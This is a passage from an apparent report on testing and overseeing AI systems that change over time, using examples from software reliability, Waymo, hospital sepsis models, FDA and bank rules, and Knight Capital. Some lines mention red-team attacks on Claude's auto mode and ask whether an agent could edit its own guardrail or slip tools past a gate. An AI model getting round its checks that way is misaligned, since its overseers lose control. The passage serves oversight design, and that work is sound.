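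Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much depends on whether the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail together is about

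3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

per run. With one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this can happen even when the teams never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that adding a second version brings some gain over a single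 version.

For a bank, this is a reason to prefer guardrails that use different information from the agent. A gate that checks the telephone log does not have to read the smudged invoice. A second model from another vendor is probably better than a copy of the first, but the bank would have to measure how much better on faults its agent actually made. Such faults are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 for Claude Code's checker, which missed nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

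### What a clean test can show

If a guardrail fails on a share p of trials, independently each time, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 such trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

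A guardrail whose failure rate is right at the limit of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing this test, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit. If one failure occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

The rule also helps in interpreting other people's results. Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks on Claude models in auto mode all failed, which puts the success rate below about 0.4%. A fraudster who sends 10,000 forged invoices might still get as many as 40 through. This estimate assumes that the fraudster's attacks resemble the 720, but a real attacker would look for ones that don't.

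An agent that takes a million actions a day completes three million in three days, but those actions count as trials only if somebody knows which ones went wrong. Staff who check 25 actions a day would need about 330 years to review all three million.

### The limits of testing

For the most dangerous systems, testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers would wait an average of over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

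Repairing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli examined a real program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the failure rate an aircraft would need. To reach that rate, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program at normal speed.

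Testing takes less time when a system can process inputs faster in tests than it receives them in use. A system that receives one input a day, but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. An action gate can process recorded payments far faster than real ones arrive, so this argument applies less to it than to flight software.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no other information should believe after a time t₀ without failure. Their answer is

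chance of a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so after 1,000 clean hours there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion clean hours has to watch for a billion hours, or bring strong evidence from elsewhere. A good record for the development method is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has succeeded on all eight of the products built with it, the corresponding estimate for the ninth is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

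*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective, found that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now whether the test equipment, and the answers it treats as correct, could be trusted. The paper also objected to readings of the earlier work as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit varies with the system and the evidence.

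A payment company can still test whether a guardrail lets through at most 50 faults per million actions. Checking 60,000 actions and finding no faults would support that claim. The papers' objection applies to claims that a system will practically never cause a catastrophe, because no feasible test can support them.

Drift weakens even the modest claims. The formulas assume that p stays constant, and Butler and Finelli note that if it changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period and need even more trials. Littlewood and Strigini add that test inputs have to be representative of real use, and that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from a bad repair. Suppose the company has three million clean trials from March. By June, 10% of the work is of a kind the trials did not include, and the guardrail fails on 1% of that new work. The overall failure rate is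 0.1%, a thousand times the rate that the March trials seemed to rule out.

If the company replaces a model instead, it can rerun the March inputs on the new version and recover much of the evidence. If an action gate is only a few lines of code, the company can also read the code and prove what the gate does. The remaining uncertainty is then in the facts the gate receives, such as whether the telephone log is complete.

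### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has unusually extensive evidence from real use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, these rates amount to about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, so chance cannot explain the difference.

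The size of the benefit is less certain. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure is 90%. The choice of human drivers for comparison probably explains much of the difference between the two San Francisco figures. Waymo's injury-crash rate is slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

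Those benchmarks exclude freeways, where Waymo began public rides in November 2025. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Video from the next day shows another trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had occurred on May 18. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the ban was Waymo's second freeway halt in California that year.

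The good record and the ban are compatible. Construction closures are a tiny part of all driving, so a car could handle them badly with almost no effect on its average. The absence of injuries is also weak reassurance, because even if the three cars' incursions were independent, three harmless ones would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of injury as high as 63% each time. Nothing in the reports shows that the cars had drifted. They may have had this weakness all along and met more closures as freeway service grew. But *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV said the incursions had recurred despite corrective action, so whatever evidence Waymo had that its repair worked was not enough.

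California judged adequacy separately for each use, withdrawing approval for freeways but letting Waymo's service continue on ordinary streets. Some passengers will travel in cars with human drivers instead. If Waymo also crashes much less than people do on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, but we can't determine that from surface-street figures. Waymo will continue to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car as a fallback, which is a sensible way to collect the missing evidence.

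### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers have long used the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, to specify how reliable a protective system must be. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the probability of failure on demand must be below 10% at level 1 and below 0.01% at level 4. For a function in frequent or continuous use, there must be fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1 and fewer than one per 100 million hours at level 4.

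A guardrail that faces 1,000 faults a day belongs on the hourly scale. If it misses 5% of them, it misses about two an hour, which is about 200,000 times too many for level 1, although a 5% miss rate might seem low enough. This standard is harsh for a payment guardrail, because a misdirected payment rarely injures anyone. It is fairer for a guardrail on an agent that sets drug doses or switches power lines. In those uses, a guardrail that misses a few percent of faults could be enough only if faults were very rare, so the engineers would first have to limit what the agent can do.

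The standard also recommends development practices for each level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what following these practices shows about a program's reliability. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails less than once in a million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at level 4, even though it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the reliability that level requires.

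### Safety cases and staged deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever writes one does not have to follow a fixed list of practices but must show why this particular system meets its limit. A bank's case might begin with the claim that the payment agent will cause less than £250,000 of harm a day. Supporting claims would cover the fault rate, the miss rate, the daily cap and the staff who take over, each with its test results.

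The case should cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Akkil and colleagues argue that safety analysis should examine the whole deployed system, including the other agents and the environment, and not just the model. Their simulated towns are limited evidence for this, but the payment agent example also supports it, because that agent's rate of telephone calls halved as a result of a change to a different agent.

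One criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want approval, and so tend to look for evidence in favour. Another is that they combine different kinds of evidence by informal judgement, which Littlewood and Strigini found often unconvincing. Doubt about the argument can also outweigh the number it supports. Suppose a case claims a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true rate is one in a thousand. The expected rate is then

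0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or 11 times the claim. More testing under the same mistaken assumptions would not reduce it.

A safety case written once also goes out of date as the system drifts. Some engineers therefore favour versions that they update during use, sometimes called dynamic safety cases, which tie each assumption to a measurement and a planned response:

| Assumption | Measurement | Response if it fails |
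|---|---|---|
| The guardrail misses at most 5% of faults | 200 planted faults each week | Staff approve all payments to new accounts |
| Foreign invoices are at most 10% of the work | A daily count | Send the excess to staff and retest on the new mix |
| Staff can recall a wrong payment for 24 hours | A monthly trial recall | Lower the daily cap |
| The model, harness and gate are the approved versions | An automatic check at every start | Restore the approved versions |

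This works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down. Some measurements will arrive weeks late, and a vendor can change a model without changing its name. Under commercial pressure, the owner may also raise the limit from 5% to 8% instead of stopping the agent, so somebody without a stake in the product should have to approve any change to the limits.

Staged deployment begins with narrow, closely checked use and widens as evidence accumulates. The bank might start with payments below £100, check every one, and then raise the limit. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests widening slowly. If the only evidence is 30 clean days, the probability of three more clean days is 91%, but the probability of another 30 is only 50%. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest that some systems could begin under looser requirements, if people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk.

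Each stage mainly provides evidence about its own conditions. A month of small payments reveals little about large ones, which attract different fraudsters. Waymo expands in steps, from closed courses to phased tests on public roads. Its cars drove on California's freeways for years before carrying the public there, but they still entered construction zones. Staging limits how many people a fault can harm before someone finds it, and it provides a way to roll back a system that drifts. After a major update, the bank can return the agent to an earlier stage and widen its use again as the new version performs well.

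### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who approves a guardrail should be able to answer these questions:

- What is the limit on remaining harm, for which use, and who chose it?
- How many cases lie behind the fault rate, miss rate and false alarm rate, and how old are they?
- Did the miss rate come from the agent's own faults or from faults that testers invented?
- Which inputs would mislead both the agent and the guardrail?
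- How soon does a wrong action become irreversible, and does the whole response fit within that time?
- Who or what takes over, how many stopped actions a day can it handle, and how often does it get them wrong?
- When does the approval lapse? There should be a fixed date, and also triggers such as a new model, an edit to the harness, a new kind of work or a miss rate above the limit.
- Can the agent alter its own guardrail? It might be able to edit the rules, write to the records that a gate checks, or create a tool that the gate does not cover. In the simulated town, agents could write new tools and, if a vote approved them, add them for everyone.

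## What healthcare requires before and after an AI system is put to use

A hospital may never learn that an AI system's advice was wrong, whereas a bank usually finds out eventually that it paid the wrong account, because somebody is missing money. If software rates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) as low and the patient dies two days later, the record may show only that a very ill person died.

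Treatment also changes the outcome that the software predicts. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Nurses respond to the alerts, and early treatment prevents 20 of those cases. The records now show sepsis in only 20 of the 100 flagged patients, so the alert looks half as accurate as it was. A model retrained on these records would rate similar patients as lower risk, and nurses would reach them later. The bank could correct the same problem in its fraud model by investigating a random sample of blocked payments, but a hospital can't leave a random sample of flagged patients untreated to see who develops sepsis.

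Switching a tool off can also do harm if staff depend on it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites software for reading mammograms that made radiologists worse at detecting disease because they relied on it too much. If their skills have also faded, they will do worse without the software than they did before it arrived.

### Why clinical models drift

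Finlayson and colleagues list many causes of data shift in hospitals. Most are ordinary events that nobody would think of as a change to an AI system:

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | An urban hospital takes over rural clinics | The mix of cases changes |
| Treatment | Doctors prescribe statins, which lower the risk of heart disease | Models built on earlier patients overestimate the risk |
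| Tests | A new blood test detects much smaller amounts of troponin, a sign of heart damage | A detectable level no longer means the same thing |
| Records software | A routine update changes how the software defines a variable | The model receives different numbers for the same patient |
| Payment | Hospitals are paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death | Staff record sepsis more often, even if no more patients have it |

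The records update is behavioural drift under the definition used here, because the whole system responds differently to the same patient. The payment change alters the labels, so a hospital that checks its model against recorded diagnoses could see the measured accuracy change even if the model and the patients have stayed the same.

The letter recommends that IT departments flag any change that affects a predictive model's inputs, and that clinicians have an easy way to report odd results. It also suggests first running a model in a new setting with its output hidden from clinicians. This produces local evidence before the model can affect anyone's treatment, and it prevents treatment prompted by the model from changing the outcomes it is trying to predict.

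### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

The best-known clinical case of drift involves the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other records, according to MedCity News (2021), and each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert.

At the University of Michigan's hospital, events in spring 2020 went roughly as follows:

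1. The first COVID-19 patients arrived, and hospitals cancelled planned operations. The remaining patients were fewer and sicker.
2. Nurses reported that the model was producing too many sepsis alerts.
3. In April, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the hospital paused the alerts. The decision came from its committee on clinical AI, whose chair is one of the letter's authors.

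Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alerts to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever was a fairly good sign of bacterial sepsis, but during it many patients had fevers caused by a virus. In the earlier notation, both P_t(x) and P_t(y|x) had changed, but the model had not.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later measured the rise in alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted scores of 6 or more as alerts, at most one per patient per day, and aligned each system's data to its first COVID-19 case.

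| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The cancelled operations explain only part of the rise in the share of patients who set off alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 patients absent by the third week would have set off an alert, that share would have risen only from 9% to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were different or sicker.

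The share of patients with an alert gave an earlier signal than the number of alerts. After two weeks the share had risen substantially, but the number was up only 9% because the hospitals had fewer patients. The population stability index that lenders use would have been slow to detect the change. Calculated for patients with and without an alert, it comes to 0.10 in the third week and 0.14 in the fifth, far below the usual limit of 0.25, and the nurses noticed the change before the index would have reached that limit.

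Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, which means many of the alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. Pausing the alerts could still have been sensible, because staff were short of time and the procedures that follow a sepsis alert mostly assume a bacterial infection.

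The model also had serious faults before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. These misses happened before the pandemic, so the shift it caused can't explain them, although the article connects the two. One likely cause is the training data. According to MedCity News, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and defined its onset as the time a clinician intervened. A model trained this way can learn to predict that a doctor is about to act, and that prediction is of little use to the doctor.

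The same study found that the model rarely caught cases that staff had not already flagged, so switching off the alert and relying on staff's own judgement probably delayed diagnosis for few patients. A hospital with a better model would have faced a harder choice. Before an emergency, a hospital needs to know how many cases only the model catches, so that it can decide whether to switch the alert off.

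### How fast clinical models change

Drift in a hospital isn't always sudden, and a steady alert rate doesn't show that a model is accurate. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with a sepsis alert was 9% or 10% every week, but the model missed most sepsis cases during a similarly stable period.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) measured a slower change in a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it originally had, assuming staff act on any predicted risk above 10%. The decline is modest for such a long gap, but in a unit that admits 2,000 patients a year, it would mean about 20 more missed cases and 140 more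 false alarms annually.

The team also tried to adapt a model trained on data from 2008 to 2016 by adding 1,500 recent records without diagnoses. Such records are cheap and available immediately, but the adapted model missed about as many cases as one trained only on the older data.

This test used old records, and nobody used the model's scores to treat those patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study of software that predicts delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, notes that researchers have evaluated most such models only on past data and that their live performance remains understudied. There is therefore no good basis for quoting a typical rate of drift in medicine. The sepsis results alone range from weeks of stability to a month in which the share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

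### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. A strict reading of that process would require a new application for every significant update, which would discourage makers from repairing a model that had drifted. The FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes in its first application and the FDA authorises them along with the device.

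The agency published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued it again in August 2025, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reports:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them;
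- an assessment of their effects.

For example, the maker of a sepsis model might propose to retrain it every year on patients from at least five hospitals. The plan would specify the test data and the passing standard, such as catching 80% of sepsis cases with no more false alarms than the current version. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application; otherwise, the maker has to keep the old version or go back to the FDA. A change to the device's intended use, such as using an adult model on children, would also require a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers all three main routes to market.

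This is a sound way to control updates, because the maker has to set the pass mark before it knows how the new version performs. But a plan only authorises updates, and somebody still has to notice that the model needs one. Michigan's alerts rose within three weeks, before anyone could have collected data on enough COVID-19 patients with confirmed diagnoses to retrain and test a new version. The hospital needed permission to stop using the model, which it already had.

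A plan also does not control changes that others make. A hospital can alter its records software, and doctors can adopt a new treatment. If the device relies on a language model that another company hosts, that company might change the service without telling the maker. The maker can write tests for some of these events into its plan, but only for those it foresees.

The FDA has recognised this gap. In September 2025, it requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics to track, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response. Practitioners had put much the same questions to NIST that spring. A request for comment does not oblige makers to monitor anything.

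### Software that escapes review

A change control plan applies only to software that the FDA reviews, which excludes a lot of clinical software. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted Epic's sepsis tool since 2017 without any FDA review. No formal system monitored the tool across sites, and nobody had to report centrally if a patient received poor care because of it, so each hospital had to find problems itself.

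US law exempts software for administration, such as billing and scheduling, and most software that only stores or displays records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software:

- must not analyse medical images or signals from medical instruments;
- must display or analyse medical information;
- must support a health professional's decision;
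- must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA has revised its guidance on this line more than once, including in January 2026. The last condition is the most doubtful safeguard because it covers what a professional is able to review, and a busy one may review less. Only 13.6% of Claude Code testers refused a dangerous command when they had the chance.

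Once a device is on sale, US rules rely heavily on incident reports. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. Since June 2025, Great Britain has had stricter rules, which require manufacturers to run a surveillance system for as long as a device is in use, collect and analyse data on its performance, and report most serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. EU device law, which applies alongside the EU AI Act, also requires manufacturers to actively collect performance data.

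Active surveillance is better suited to detecting drift than incident reporting, because a report depends on someone suspecting the software. A death from missed sepsis often looks like an ordinary death from illness, so a model that misses 10% more cases may produce no incident that anyone recognises. The British rules still let the manufacturer judge which data would reveal a problem, and they do not cover software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device.

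### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The pilot is a clear example of staged deployment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

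1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. The system then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions each day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

Reports differ on whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or covers about 500 more patients after the first 100. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the later endpoint, based on an interview with Nolla's chief medical adviser.

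By the rule of three, if 100 patients were reviewed without an error, the error rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%. These figures assume that the reviewing physicians catch every error. If they miss half, 500 reviews that find no error show only that the rate is below about 1.2%.

A perfect first stage is also unlikely. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4% during the pilot, they will disagree about four times in the first 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreements is under 2%. Two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams, so a disagreement need not be an error. The state and the company therefore need a written definition of an error before they can use the count to decide whether to move to the next stage.

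These numbers are too small to detect rare harms reliably. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction that the system should have foreseen, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have one.

Nolla's strongest protection is the system's narrow scope. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system can select only from preapproved treatments. It prescribes no oral medication, and KSL reports that anything other than a topical treatment goes to the company's clinicians. If ordinary software enforces these limits, they will hold even if the model drifts. Harm also develops fairly slowly, so a physician who spots a bad prescription the next day can usually tell the patient to stop using the cream before it does lasting damage. Daily review would be much too slow for a system that prescribed insulin.

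The third stage is the weakest against drift and has the most patients. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong, they will find one error every five weeks on average. If an update doubles the error rate, they will find one every two or three weeks, and it would take them many months to be sure anything had changed. It would be better to return the system to the first stage after every new model version and every addition to its list of treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment to Nolla's proposal, which includes its safety protocol, but an update that stays within the proposal would not need their signatures.

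An earlier Utah pilot does restart the count of physician-checked renewals for each new class of drug. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class, and about 10% of later renewals are checked at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Finding no errors in the first 250 puts the error rate for that class below 1.2%. Unlike a fixed weekly number of checks, a fixed percentage keeps pace as the number of renewals grows.

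Doctors and campaigners have objected to this approach. In April 2026, Utah's own medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that designs of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description, but continuous review has a weakness too, because people who approve hundreds of sound prescriptions tend to stop reading them. A stronger objection is that the weekly sample may be too small. A weekly sample can be adequate if it is large enough to detect a stated rise in errors within a stated time, but the descriptions of Nolla's third stage specify neither the rise nor the time.

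The pilots may also conflict with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The exemption for advice to clinicians does not seem to fit from the second stage on, because no professional sees the recommendation before the patient gets the prescription. Dinsmore reports that the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the issue was outside its purview.

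For now, Utah is the main supervisor. Nolla submits monthly reports on how many patients it has served and the outcomes it has observed. The state audits pilots using the reports companies submit and can end an agreement at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. Nolla is also not allowed to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, which gives it a reason to look for errors that would not appear in a monthly report.

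Ending Nolla's pilot early would be fairly safe because its clinicians are available by telehealth 24 hours a day and most acne can wait for an appointment. Doctronic's patients could run out of blood pressure tablets, so the state would need to arrange for someone to renew their prescriptions before switching the system off.

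## What banking requires of models and automated trading

Banks let software make decisions long before they had AI agents, and they control it in two ways. When a model estimates something, such as the chance that a borrower will default, people who did not build it check it for faults before use and again later. When software trades, fixed limits block any order that is too large, whatever produced it. These limits reduce the damage from faults that nobody has found.

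### Independent validation

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main US guidance on checking models for 15 years. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which is critical review by people who know enough to find a model's weaknesses, are independent enough to report them and have enough influence to get them fixed. The agencies also told banks to review each model at least once a year.

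On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and describes three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Do the design, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose?
- **Outcomes analysis.** How do the model's outputs compare with what later happened?
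- **Ongoing monitoring.** Does the model still perform as expected when products, clients or markets change?

Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval for later reviews. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and a bank that ignores it will not be criticized for that alone, although the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

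SR 26-2 covers the bank's frozen fraud model but not its payment agent, because generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose controls under its general risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools therefore remain subject to the general expectations for banks. SR 26-2 also excludes simple rule-based software, so its validation expectations don't apply to an action gate. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, but such a request does not create rules.

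In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The framework creates no obligations for banks either, but it ranks systems more sensibly, by the consequences of failure and by how much the system can do without a person. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 instead separates systems by technology, so it covers a statistical model's decision to refuse somebody a loan but not the same decision by a language model.

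*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have new examination questions and risk tiers for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### What periodic review assumes

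Periodic review assumes that the system in use is still the one reviewers examined. This is true of a frozen credit model, where the main risk is that the world changes. SR 26-2 fits that case well because it lists changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance and market conditions as things to monitor. In the earlier notation, these are mostly changes in P_t(x) and P_t(y|x).

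An agent can also change its own behaviour, B_t(a|x), between reviews. At the hosting company Fireworks, researchers detected about 2.2 likely model changes a year for each endpoint. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance that a model stays the same for a full year after its review is

e^(−2.2) ≈ 11%

and the first change comes after five and a half months on average. Many such changes may be trivial, but the figure leaves out the bank's own edits to the harness and everything the agent stores in memory. Two annual reviews could also have fallen on either side of Claude Code's whole decline in spring 2026, which lasted less than seven weeks.

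Reviewing the agent after each significant change would work better than reviewing it on a fixed schedule. The OCC's framework moves in this direction, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before deployment and again after a material change, a bank may document what an agent is allowed to do. It may also adapt validation to how fast the system changes. But a bank can only review changes it knows about, so it needs the repeated tests described earlier to catch silent vendor updates and gradual changes in memory.

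SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may not give the bank the code, data or methods behind a rented model. Reviewers then have to rely more on testing the model's outputs.

### Broader rules in Singapore

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines with a much wider scope on October 7, 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions must assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and control the risks of AI from outside suppliers, all in proportion to the risk involved. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) gives October 7, 2027 as the start date, with a phased introduction.

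The wide scope of the MAS guidelines avoids the American problem of applying two regimes to one decision, but it leaves open how a bank should handle an agent that changes every month. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

The UK's equivalent, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), has a narrower reach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2023) applies it only to firms with approval to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The PRA (2025) has since held two meetings with 21 firms about applying it to AI.

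### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Validation takes weeks, but trading software can lose a fortune in minutes. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its order router, the software that sends orders to the market, cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what happened:

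1. The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that told this code when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the code.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.
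3. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. Flagged orders then reached the eighth server and triggered the old code, which kept sending orders to the market without counting the shares already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.
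5. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because the flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

This was a faulty software release, not drift, because the router contained no learned model and the code on the eighth server had not changed. That code would presumably have mishandled a flagged order on any day since 2005. The release also shows that a rollback is safe only if the old version can handle current inputs.

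Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute, and the firm lacked the controls that could have stopped them. The router did not compare the orders it sent with the orders it had received. Knight had no firm-wide exposure limit that could automatically block orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, relied on a person to notice a problem, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

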